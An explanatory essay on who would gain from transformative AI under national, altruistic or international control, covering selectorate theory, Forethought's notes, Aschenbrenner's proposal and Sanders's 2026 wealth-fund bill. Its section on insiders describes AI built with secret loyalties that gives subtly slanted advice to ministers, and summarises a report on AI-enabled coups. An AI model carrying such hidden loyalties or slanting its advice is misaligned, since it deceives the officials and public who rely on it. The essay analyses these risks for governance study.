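# Who would gain from transformative AI under a national government, an altruistic project or an international one

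## What is being compared, and who could capture the gains

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence capable enough to change the economy, work and national security as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a narrower term for AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. AGI would almost certainly be transformative, but AI that automated little beyond scientific research and software engineering might be too.

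Whoever controls transformative AI will have a large say in who gains from it. The project might be run by a national government, a company or charity that says it works for all humanity, several governments together, or companies whose shares anyone in the world can buy. Writers on AI governance disagree about which of these would spread the gains most widely. They disagree partly about whom each controller would want to benefit, and partly about who could make it share the gains.

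The choice between a national, altruistic or international project matters more the further ahead the leading project gets. If several projects stay close together, they compete for customers and no single controller decides very much. If AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up the next (an "intelligence explosion"), the leader might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, says such a project might automate more than 99 percent of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a comparable system. The note calls this speculative and says its likelihood depends on how fast and how long progress runs, and on how little the project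 needs from outside suppliers. If a project did gain that much power, its internal rules would become something like a world constitution.

In December 2026 private companies lead the field, while governments supervise them and discuss taking stakes. US President Donald Trump has ruled out nationalising the leading AI companies, but when asked about taking shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might" (Stan 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). His administration already holds stakes in 41 businesses, including roughly 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, and has reportedly considered one in Nvidia (CBS News, *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*). Supervision depends largely on the companies' consent. In September six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino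 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month (CNA 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Chinese laboratories are not formally state-owned either, but officials direct them much more closely.

### Income, access and power

The gains from controlling transformative AI come in three forms. The first is income from profits, dividends and tax revenue. The second is access to the systems for one's own work, health or schooling. The third is power over what the systems do and how, which includes the power to decide who gets the income and the access.

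Income, access and power can go to different people. Suppose a country of 50 million people holds a tenth of an AI company in non-voting shares, and the company pays its shareholders $500 billion a year. The state receives $50 billion and sends every citizen $1,000, but the citizens have no say in how the company is run. A hospital abroad that pays for a subscription has access to the AI, but it gets no share of the profits and cannot stop the company from cutting it off. The engineer who decides which instructions the model will follow may earn an ordinary professional salary and hold more power than the citizens or the hospital.

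The phrase "democratising AI" often blurs these differences. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found in *Democratising AI* that AI companies used it for four separate aims: wider use of AI, wider participation in building it, wider distribution of its profits, and wider control over decisions about it. Use, profits and control correspond closely to access, income and power. Progress on one aim can set back another. For example, if the public gained real control, it might vote to restrict some systems, and people who wanted to use them would lose access.

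Their example of an AI tool for drug discovery shows how many people could benefit from a technology that few can access. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would benefit from using the tool themselves, and someone with bad intentions could use it to design toxins for chemical weapons. A licensed group could run it under tight controls while the resulting medicines went to everyone who needed them. Whether the medicines really reached everyone would depend on who controlled the group, which is one reason Seger and colleagues put decisions about governance first among the four.

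Some writers deliberately separate income from power. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, recommends that governments hold small stakes in AI companies through a ring-fenced public fund, with voting rights capped or suspended. The fund could pay for public computing or retraining, or pay citizens directly, much as Alaska distributes investment returns linked to its natural resources. Kalash wants to keep the state from controlling the companies because a government with a shareholder's influence might dictate what models may say, or shield its own investment from competition law. Citizens would instead influence the companies through legislation, regulators and courts. That seems adequate for a company those institutions can still discipline, but it would be a weak safeguard against one with a decisive strategic advantage, because the people running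 it could stop the payments and nobody could make them resume.

The cheque lacks accountability, which is the power of people outside a project to demand reasons from it, sanction it or replace its leaders. A project can have good intentions or be open without being accountable. For example, a company that publishes all its plans is open, but it is unaccountable if its readers can do nothing about them.

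### The arrangements

A national project is development of advanced AI that one country's government owns or directs. The familiar picture is the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, with the state as owner, employer and sole customer. That is the far end of a long range. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats formal seizure as the outer edge of a continuum and describes the steps by which Washington might approach it:

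- Officials begin by gaining sight of the work, through mandatory reporting, tests of new models and disclosure of large computing clusters.
- They go on to attach conditions, such as limits on who may use a model or a government say over the release of dangerous capabilities.
- The companies' operations then become entangled with the state's, through classified development, dependence on defence contracts and government direction of computing capacity.
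- Outright nationalisation becomes a serious option only if all this fails, or in a crisis.

The middle of the range is called soft nationalisation. The state controls AI companies through contracts, rules, stakes and pressure, without fully owning them. The United States has already moved some way towards this. In early 2026 the Department of War clashed with Anthropic, which had supplied its model Claude for classified work but refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Later the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had judged ready for release. Neither dispute was about who owned shares. The Cairo Review concludes that the contest has moved from ownership to authority. This matters for who gains, because such rules and pressure shift power to the state but leave the income with private investors.

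A minority stake without votes entitles a government to money but gives it no control. Some arrangements are hybrids, such as the U.S. federal government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto some corporate decisions. The percentage of a company that a government owns is therefore a poor guide to how national the project is. Chinese officials, for example, can steer laboratories without taking them over, through model registration, procurement, the allocation of computing power and party channels. They also have a reason to avoid seizing the laboratories, because a takeover could drive away the engineers who make them worth controlling.

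An altruistic project is a private or non-profit effort that says it will use advanced AI for the benefit of all people. This definition applies whether or not the founders are sincere, and it includes organisations that also sell products and need investors, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. An altruistic project is still subject to the government of the country where it is based. Forethought expects that a government would intervene once a company on its territory looked likely to build AGI first, and would end up in charge of a project it had set up in haste. If so, an altruistic project might never get to choose how to distribute the largest gains, and its promises would matter mainly in the years before the government took over.

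In an international project, several governments sponsor and oversee AI development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) collects such proposals, including a "Joint AI Safety Laboratory" and a "Multinational AGI Consortium". They usually include benefit sharing, the deliberate transfer of AI's income, access or uses to people who do not control it. The motive is partly generosity, but a share of the technology also gives countries far from the frontier a reason to sign and to accept restrictions. An international project need not be worldwide. A consortium of a dozen rich democracies would have several governments watching one another but would still exclude most of humanity.

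The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a fourth arrangement, open global investment, in which companies build AGI and people and states worldwide can buy their shares. Ownership would cross borders without a treaty. However, each investor's claim on the income would depend on how much they invested, so a family with no savings would have no claim unless its government or a fund bought shares on its behalf.

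### Three groups that could capture a national project

Capture happens when a small group takes for itself what an institution was meant to provide to a larger group. In a national project, three groups could do this, each at the expense of different people.

The widest group that could capture the gains is the nation itself, as against foreigners. People disagree about whether this counts as capture. If a government exists to serve its own citizens, keeping the gains at home is its job. It is capture only if people elsewhere have a claim on the gains. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) offers grounds for such a claim. The value of AI may depend on workers, users, writers whose text trained the models, public research, minerals and energy across many countries, so the state that hosts or taxes a leading company does not have the only legitimate claim on its profits. The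 paper does not calculate what anyone is owed, and its argument from contribution would support a larger claim for some foreigners than for others. People who hold that everyone's welfare counts equally can reach a similar conclusion without tracing who contributed what.

A political elite could also take the gains at the expense of citizens. A president or ruling party might steer contracts and dividends to allies, or use the systems to watch opponents and stay in office. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told CBS News that the American stakes give the government a financial interest in companies it also regulates, and that the administration built its portfolio without approval from Congress. Trump personally holds tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, though the White House says that outside institutions manage his investments independently.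 None of this establishes that anyone has diverted public gains, but it does show how a government stake can leave a leader and the public with financial interests in the same company.

The smallest group is the project's own staff: the officials who run it, the engineers who train the models and the security officers who control access. They could act against both citizens and politicians, because they would use the strongest systems before anyone else and understand them better than any minister. In the mild form, familiar from other agencies, staff protect their budgets and use secrecy to hide mistakes. More alarmingly, insiders could build a system that covertly serves them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) calls this secret loyalties and argues that a single project would make it easier, because fewer independent experts could detect it.

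Protecting against one of these groups can strengthen another. Secrecy that keeps out foreign spies also keeps citizens from seeing what the staff are doing. If the head of government supervises the staff closely, they have less room to act in their own interest, but the political elite has more. An altruistic project has no electorate to cheat, but it faces a similar problem with its founders, investors and employees.

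### The puzzle

A democratic government answers to its citizens, who can vote it out, challenge its laws in court and put its ministers before a legislature. But those citizens are a small part of the people whom transformative AI would affect, and foreigners can do none of these things. An altruistic project claims to serve everyone. The law binds it, and investors can press it if it is a company, but being one of its intended beneficiaries gives a person no power to sanction it or replace its leaders. Sharma and Monalisa's *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* objects that companies competing for capital and advantage largely decide for themselves how fast to proceed, even when they believe civilisation is at stake.

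A national government has a duty to its own citizens, which they can enforce, while an altruistic project promises to benefit everyone but can't be held to it by the people it promises to help. Which is better for a person depends partly on whether they live in the country in control. Suppose that only income matters, and that an altruistic project either shares equally with the whole world or keeps everything. A foreigner should then compare the chance that the project keeps its word with the fraction of the gains that a national government would pass abroad. If the government would send a twentieth of the gains to other countries, even a company with a one-in-ten chance of keeping its word is the better bet for most of humanity. A citizen of the country in control has much more to lose by switching to the project, provided the government really does share at home. This comparison doesn't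 account for power, because a controller who hands out money can still keep every decision, including whether to stop handing it out.

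## The case that a national project would concentrate the gains

The argument against national control is that a national government answers only to its own citizens, which leaves out most of humanity, and that their power over it would weaken as the AI improved. Citizens have that power partly because the state needs their taxes, work and military service, and AI could end all of those needs. Voters and ministers could also lose control of the staff who run the systems.

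### Keeping the gains at home

A leader who sends AI income abroad loses votes. Suppose a project earns its government $500 billion a year, and a minister proposes giving a fifth of that to other countries. At the next election, the opposition will point out that the $100 billion could have paid for tax cuts or hospitals, and the foreigners who would gain from the transfer can't vote. Even an unselfish minister therefore has an electoral reason to keep the money in the country.

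Selling foreign customers access to a model also creates security risks. A foreign army could use the same model that a hospital uses to find flaws in its software. Rivals could also catch up by training their own models on the better model's answers, which is called distillation. Because a government can't be sure who is behind an account, one that cares about its lead has a reason to keep its best systems from foreign customers in general.

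That reason might always apply. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recounts asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies on offer implied "the larger, the better" for the US lead. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes one such policy: the US Department of Commerce has tightened its rules on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese firms, and Asia now has spare data-centre capacity.

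Those rules bind private companies, so a government can evidently withhold technology without owning it. They also target one rival, so they are poor evidence of how Washington would treat Kenya or Japan. State ownership would change how much resistance such rules meet at home. A company that earns money from foreign customers has a strong reason to lobby against losing them, while a project funded from the state budget has much less reason to, unless the finance ministry comes to depend on the sales.

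### A ruling group that no longer needs the public

How much rulers share may depend less on their character than on how many people's support they need. This is the central idea of selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues developed. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in office. A leader can reward the coalition with private goods that only its members receive, such as cash and contracts, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as schools and safe streets.

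Whether a leader does better to reward supporters with private goods or public ones depends on how many supporters the leader needs. Dividing $100 billion among a coalition of 10,000 generals, officials and business owners would give each at most $10 million, more than any school system could be worth to them. Dividing it among 50 million voters would give each at most $2,000, and most of them would probably gain more from good schools, hospitals and courts. On this theory, democracies share widely because their leaders need the support of too many people to bribe them all. Foreigners have no say in choosing the leader, so they get only what the coalition is willing to let them have.

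AI could shrink the winning coalition even if the constitution stayed the same. This argument, known as "the intelligence curse", starts from the fact that governments invest in people partly because they recover some of the cost, such as that of a school, through later taxes. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the revenue of the average state in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and most of the rest came from what people earned and spent. If AI did most of the work, the money would come from whoever owned the AI. In a national project that is the government itself, so it would get little or nothing back for educating a child.

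Workers and soldiers also have leverage because they can refuse to do their jobs. A general strike can bring down a government, and so can an army that will not fire on a crowd. Automated power stations and police drones would remove both threats. People would still have the vote, but an election removes a president only because officials count the ballots honestly, judges uphold the result and soldiers will not defend the loser. If machines that obey the president do those jobs, the president may need only the few people who control the machines.

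This is an incentive, which would take time to reshape institutions. Courts and parties that were strong before the money arrived might survive it, as they have in some oil states but not others. A ruler whose economy had grown a hundredfold could also keep everyone comfortable for a few percent of income, though people would then have income but no power.

The incentive isn't unique to national ownership, because a state that lives on taxes from three private AI companies needs ordinary taxpayers about as little as one that owns the AI. The narrower problem with national ownership is that it puts the income, the AI and the army under one executive. A private owner, even a greedy one, can sue the government, fund the opposition or refuse a use of its models, as Anthropic did over mass surveillance.

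### Insiders with exclusive access

Seizing a state has usually taken many hands. Plotters need soldiers to hold the capital, officials to keep the ministries running and a good number of people to keep quiet beforehand. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could replace most of these people and so let a very small group take power. They are concerned about three things in particular:

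- Leaders could build AI systems that are openly loyal to them personally, and use these in the army and bureaucracy in place of people who might refuse an illegal order.
- Insiders could build secret loyalties into AI that ministers and the public rely on.
- A few people could have the strongest systems to themselves, and use them to plan, hack or design weapons while everyone else made do with weaker ones.

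A head of government can order that the AI be openly loyal to them. The project's staff are better placed to give it secret loyalties or exploit exclusive access to it, and they could use either method against the head of government too.

Forethought gives the example of a secretly loyal system whose advice subtly favours the interests of a small group. A minister might ask the project's own AI whether the project's budget is too large, whether its secrecy rules are too strict and whether its director can be trusted. Slightly slanted answers over several years could greatly benefit the staff, and the minister would have no comparable system to check them against.

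The coup report's argument is based on what capable systems would make possible, since there is no case to study. Having several projects would not remove the risk of a coup. Forethought concedes that in a fierce race, a chief executive may find it easier to justify moving fast without proper checks, which would also make it easier to plant a hidden loyalty in an AI system.

### What a single project would change

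If a government owned one AI project among several, outsiders could compare its systems with the others. The danger is much greater if it has the only one. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined that case in Forethought's note on a single Western (more or less American) project. By centralisation they mean that one project does all the pre-training, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of data. The government would either merge the existing projects or shut down all but the leader.

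The government might be able to centralize frontier AI development without buying any companies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, under which a US president can compel companies to accept defence contracts and can control the distribution of essential materials and facilities. Read literally, the act might let the government take so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether a president could do this without Congress or the courts is disputed.

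With its competitors gone, the project would have more resources than any of them had. It would also lose its best-informed critics, the engineers at rival laboratories, who have the skill to find a hidden loyalty in its AI systems and a commercial reason to expose it. Competing companies have to convince customers that their systems serve the customer, but a monopoly could avoid this.

Outsiders would also have less access to AI. A company that holds back its best model loses customers to one that doesn't, so competition brings better systems to more people sooner and at lower prices. A sole project could keep its strongest systems for itself as long as it liked. Forethought is describing systems powerful enough to let people reshape their lives, so people without them would lose power as well as convenience.

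A commenter on Forethought's note objected that a monopolist would have a strong incentive to sell access to its AI. It could charge far more than its costs, and it might need the revenue if the government didn't want to cover those costs. The reply was that the monopolist could sell a weaker model at a large mark-up and keep the best one to entrench its position. If so, customers would pay monopoly prices and still fall behind the monopolist.

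A single project would also work more closely with the executive. The US government will work closely with AGI developers however many there are, but five projects would have to share the president's attention. A single project would also get more use of the state's other resources. The project and the executive might otherwise have checked each other, but they would become less independent.

Forethought concludes that centralisation is "probably net bad" because of this concentration of power, but calls the judgement very uncertain. Hadshar and Davidson accept that they would be wrong if only a single project could protect its models from theft, or if regulation failed to restrain a race between Western companies. The judgement also depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control, and they put the chance of a catastrophe from that cause below 10 percent. Someone who put it at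 50 percent might accept a good deal of concentrated power in exchange for a more careful project. Hadshar and Davidson also think that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them.

A single project could even spread power more widely. If competing American companies would have pulled so far ahead of China that the United States could dominate it, a clumsy merger that slowed them down would leave China with more of its power. Forethought mentions this scenario for completeness but gives it little weight, because it depends on so many conditions.

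Barnett and Scher (2025) are more worried in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the world to be able to halt frontier AI development. Of the four scenarios they compare, they rate the risk of locking in something harmful, such as a stable global dictatorship, "high" for a US national project and "mid" for the other three, including continued private development under light regulation. But they rate the risk of misuse by terrorists and other malicious actors "low" for the national project and "high" for private development. These ratings are two researchers' judgement, but the ones for misuse are a reminder that wide access also harms people.

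### How large the lead is, and how long it might last

Withholding, monopoly pricing and coups all work better the further behind everyone else is. If foreigners can download a model that is nearly as good, shutting them out achieves little. According to Forethought, Davidson usually takes a decisive strategic advantage to mean control of more than 99 percent of economic output, with the ability to keep it indefinitely. Barnett and Scher point out that to get a decisive advantage, a national project would have to keep its lead in AI and then convert that lead into dominance over other countries, both of which are difficult.

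In late 2026 the measured leads are short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate from Mozilla that open-weight models trail by three to six months, and an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that China's GLM 5.3 trails Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months. It adds that Chinese models could fall nine months behind as chips become harder to rent and American companies get better at blocking distillation.

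A model that is a few months behind can still be much less capable. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into an index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47. But a weaker model is good enough for much practical work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in August that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could handle many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. If the US government nationalised the leading companies now and cut off foreign customers, a hospital in Nairobi could switch to a model a few months behind.

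But these measurements come from a market in which the leaders sell access to very good models. If a sole project did not sell access to its models, its rivals could not distil them. Many observers think that distillation explains much of the Chinese laboratories' progress, though several of the laboratories deny it. Other effects would work against the project. Forethought expects that centralisation might bring bureaucracy and less innovation, and might provoke China into a faster programme and more determined theft. It is unclear which effects would be larger.

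Automated research could turn a lead of months into a much larger one. AI companies already use their models for part of their own research, and Qian counts self-improving AI among the obvious ways to widen the American lead. Suppose AI speeds up a project's research tenfold, and its rival reaches the same point three months later. By then, the leader has made thirty months of progress at the old pace. With a twofold speed-up, it would have made six. If the speed-up kept growing, the gap in ability would grow too, even though the rival would still reach each stage only three months after the leader. If research ran short of chips or had to wait for slow experiments, the rival might catch up.

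So the argument is weak against a national project with leads like those of December 2026, but much stronger against one that automates its research before anyone else does. A government that creates a single project with leads like those could still be running it if the project later becomes the first to automate its research.

### Legal checks, resale and a project confined to pre-training

A government could bind its own project by law. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a civilian board of technical experts, which Congress would authorize to block the project from training a new model or using it internally. At each major step, the staff would have to show the board that it was safe to proceed, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. One precedent for choosing members is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms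 them, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a specialised inspector general and protected channels for staff who object. The Secretary of Defense must already send Congress the findings of the department's inspector general twice a year and publish them within 60 days, except for material that could threaten national security. That exception might cover most of a report on a secret AI project.

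These checks are mainly about safety. The board would stay out of decisions about the AI's strategic use, as far as those can be separated from safety, and Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the risk of concentrated power for others to study. Such a board could approve a model as safe and then have no say if the president reserved it for political allies.

Rules about sales would do more to spread the gains. The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, so customers could choose between sellers even though every product came from one source. Forethought also suggests restricting the project's right to make money, lobby politicians, buy advertising or invest in the media.

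The discussion of Forethought's note includes a more radical version, a project limited almost entirely to pre-training. It would train the base model, test it for catastrophic risks and do any further training needed for that work. More than five private companies would then adapt the model, build products and sell access. Only the project would be allowed to do ever larger training runs, so Western companies would not race each other to do them, and competition among the sellers would keep prices down.

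The project would still be allowed to make AI agents that carry out AI research, the ability that could produce a runaway lead. Its staff would have the strongest system in the country before any company received a copy. Companies would also depend on the project for every new model, so it could punish one of them by delivering late. The proposal would therefore do more to protect customers' access than to protect anyone from the project's insiders.

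Forethought's general objection is that checks on a single project would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A company that stops selling its best model while its competitors keep selling theirs loses customers, whatever its managers intended and even if no official is watching. A sole project that breaks a rule loses nothing unless the president, Congress or the courts punish it, and by then they might depend on the project or fear it. The government could also repeal the rule, perhaps in an emergency that only the project's staff could assess.

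Competition also has a weakness, because one company could pull far ahead. It might then gain more from using its best model for research than from selling it. Forethought proposes that outsiders oversee how such a company trains its models. The company would also have to offer cheap access to models close to its best, and sell other projects the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power. Hadshar and Davidson think that measures like these, done well, could make a decisive advantage very unlikely.

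So even the arrangement they prefer needs a government that will enforce rules against a very powerful company. An advantage of this arrangement is that rival companies would have the expertise to notice a breach and a strong interest in reporting it.

More rivals also mean more places to steal a model from. One commenter on Forethought's note gave an example with invented numbers, in which hackers have a 50 percent chance of success against a single project and a 33 percent chance against each of three. If the three attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70 percent (1 − 0.67³). However, the government might be able to secure three companies just as well as one.

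A later comment in the same discussion favoured two projects over one or six. Each would have a competitor able to expose it, and there would be fewer models to guard than with six. The market might support two, since by Forethought's reckoning two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs if AGI brings in more than double what it costs to train.

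## The case that national control is the fairest available option

People who favour national control can accept much of the argument about concentrated power, because they claim only that the alternatives are worse. Citizens may have little control over their government, but they have even less over a company, since voters can remove a president while customers who dislike a chief executive can only stop buying. A government can also tax the people who gain from automation and pay those who lose by it, whether or not the winners agree. It already has the tax records and payment systems to do this. A company that wanted to pay every citizen an income would have to build these from nothing, and its shareholders could later decide to stop the payments.

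The argument works only for democratic governments. Chinese voters can't remove the Communist Party, so the argument gives little reason to prefer a Chinese state project to a Chinese company.

### If the first project might rule the world

The choice of controller matters most if the first AGI project might become, in effect, a world government. The philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar concluded in Forethought's note on AGI and world government that this possibility makes a government-led project more attractive than a private one. Company boards exist to supervise managers on behalf of shareholders, and have been neither designed nor tested for governing political power. Democracy is the best way of governing political power that people have tried, and governments have far more legitimacy than companies to do so.

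MacAskill and Hadshar describe how a private project could go wrong, depending on whose instructions the AGI ultimately follows. If it follows the chief executive, the result is probably autocracy. If it is meant to follow the board, the chief executive might outwit the directors, collude with them or, once the AGI is running, ignore them. Even a board that resisted the chief executive would answer to the company's largest shareholders, who are probably a small fraction of society.

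MacAskill and Hadshar also compare how many people each arrangement would represent, because they are interested in the diversity of moral views that would shape the long-term future. Going from one ruler to an electorate of a hundred million multiplies the number by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion people multiplies it by only about ten. By that measure, even one country's democracy captures most of what matters, and the second hundred million voters probably do add fewer new views than the first. The same reasoning doesn't apply to income, because a family in Peru gets no money from the American electorate being large.

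Their other argument is that a private project wouldn't stay private. A government has far more armed force than any company on its territory. It can watch the company's progress and take it over, or threaten to. If so, the choice is between a government project planned in advance and one improvised in a crisis. MacAskill and Hadshar would rather have several governments in charge than one, but a hasty takeover would leave no time to bring in others, and little time to settle who gets the income or who can dismiss the director.

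However, the state's power to intervene also counts in favour of a private project. MacAskill and Hadshar themselves think a private company is the least likely project to become a world government, because its own government could stop it. Nobody within the country has that power over a government project, although foreign countries might threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment. MacAskill and Hadshar hold their view weakly and don't argue that a government-led project is best overall.

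### Security and the chain of command

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the security case for an American government project in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thinks no private company could protect a superintelligent model (one much smarter than any human) if stealing it became the top priority of Chinese intelligence. The government could vet and monitor the researchers, move them into secure buildings and guard the data centres. A plan to share the gains fairly is worth much less if a hostile state has a copy of the model and can use it for its own ends.

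He also argues that superintelligence would at first be the most powerful weapon, and democracies decided long ago that elected governments should control the weapons. The US military could already seize the country. To prevent this, Americans rely on courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders, not on private companies with their own nuclear arsenals. By contrast, he writes, the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back within days.

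The institutions Aschenbrenner trusts have lasted for centuries, but throughout that time rulers needed soldiers and clerks, whom AI might replace. He does want some protection against secrecy at the top, since even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project. He suggests that Congress should be involved this time and that the Senate should confirm key officials. He admits that hardly anyone has worked out how the other checks would operate.

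His plan would give the state the power and leave much of the income in private hands. The leading AI companies and cloud providers might merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture that worked with the Department of Defense as Boeing does. The government would keep the military uses. Once the world was stable, companies could sell civilian products, just as Boeing drew on its bombers to build the 707 airliner. The United States would make other countries an offer like Atoms for Peace, its 1950s programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. If they gave up building their own superintelligence, they would receive the peaceful benefits of the American one and a promise that it wouldn't be used to attack them.

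Americans without shares would therefore gain mainly through taxes and better products, and foreigners would gain whatever the offer contained. The American government would also decide when the danger had passed and civilian sales could begin. Nobody in Washington could tell Qian how large a lead over China would be enough, so the wait might be long.

Aschenbrenner expected the project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. As of December 2026 the companies are still separate and private, but the period he gave has not ended.

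### Taking the companies without paying

The national security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, also compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction, but he thinks the government should take the AI companies from their owners without paying them, perhaps by using the Defense Production Act. He regards this as a question of sovereignty and thinks the people must win. Some readers had mistaken an earlier version of his argument for a call for a bailout, and one pointed out that France paid owners huge sums when it nationalised companies in the 1980s.

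Who gains depends heavily on what the government pays for the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders estimates that a half stake in the largest American AI companies is worth about $7 trillion, so the whole would be worth about $14 trillion. Buying them at that price would cost about $41,000 for every American, and today's shareholders would receive in cash the value of the profits that investors expect the companies to make. The public would gain only if the companies did better than investors expected. If the government paid nothing, the public would get the full value, at the expense of foreign investors and pension savers as well as billionaires.

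The US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, so the courts would probably stop an outright seizure. The Defense Production Act also gives its powers to the president, so although Ackerman wants the people to benefit, they would depend on whoever held that office.

### What the American proposals of 2026 would give the public

Sanders has the most detailed plan for public ownership. On 18 June 2026 he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing hardware, advanced robotics or large AI models. Each company would have to issue new shares to a public fund until the fund owned half of it. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and a founder's 20 percent stake would fall to 10 percent. A company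 with other lines of business would have to split off its AI business within 90 days.

The fund would get votes as well as money. It would receive half of every class of shares, so founders couldn't keep control through a special class with extra votes. With half the votes it could block anything that needed a majority, and it would usually win, because many small shareholders never vote. A seven-member commission would cast the votes and appoint as many directors as the fund's shares allowed. Those directors could put public safety, worker welfare, fair competition or the environment ahead of profit, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for it.

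The income is less certain. In his summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Sanders says the fund could begin by paying everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. That would be 5 percent of $7 trillion, or $350 billion, divided among about 340 million people. But the bill only authorises Congress to spend that amount. Congress could spend the money on housing or health care instead, or spend less.

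According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the fund couldn't sell its shares, and Sanders expects company dividends to cover the payments, though he acknowledged that many AI firms aren't profitable. For the fund to collect $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private shareholders would receive the same dividend on their half. Sanders told AP (*Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*, 2026) that the public wouldn't lose money even if the AI bubble burst. He is right in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who had come to rely on the payments would still lose them.

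The Independent Commission for Democratic AI might also be less independent than its name suggests. The president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) explains that Congress had protected members of the Federal Trade Commission in almost the same words. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against that protection on 29 June, eleven days after Sanders introduced his bill.

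DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) concludes that presidents can now dismiss the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will. A president could therefore probably dismiss commissioners who voted the fund's shares against the president's wishes, though the Senate would have to confirm their replacements. A new version of the bill might model the fund on the Federal Reserve, whose independence the court upheld on the same day, but it is unclear whether the court would accept such independence for a fund that owns AI companies.

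Sanders justifies the fund by arguing that AI draws its value from "humanity's collective intelligence" and that its wealth must benefit humanity. Yet his bill would spend the money only on people in the United States. A novelist in Lagos whose books helped train the models would receive nothing from the fund.

The companies have discussed giving up much less. Stan writes that OpenAI reportedly offered Washington a 5 percent stake in July, while Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic. Altman also suggested that other leading AI companies contribute a similar share to a government-run fund, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5 percent, and the fund paid out at the rate he proposes, each American would get about $100 a year. The votes attached to the shares might be worth even less. The government got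 no board seat when it took its stake in Intel, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*.

In April OpenAI had proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The fund would invest in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens, according to the passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. That would spread the risk more widely than Sanders's fund, which would hold only AI companies. But OpenAI left policymakers and companies to work out who would pay for the fund, as The Decoder points out. Sanders told reporters he wanted to go further than Altman and give the public "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments.

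President Trump has been vaguer. In June he spoke of giving the American public "pieces" of the industry and making the public a partner in it. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*, citing Semafor, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use the shares to start investment accounts for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Bessent's version would give nothing directly to adults without children.

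Since October, Trump has talked more about the chipmaker Nvidia. He said on 23 November that he would have "loved" to take a stake in it but worried about legal problems such as insider trading, according to CBS News. A day later he told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late".

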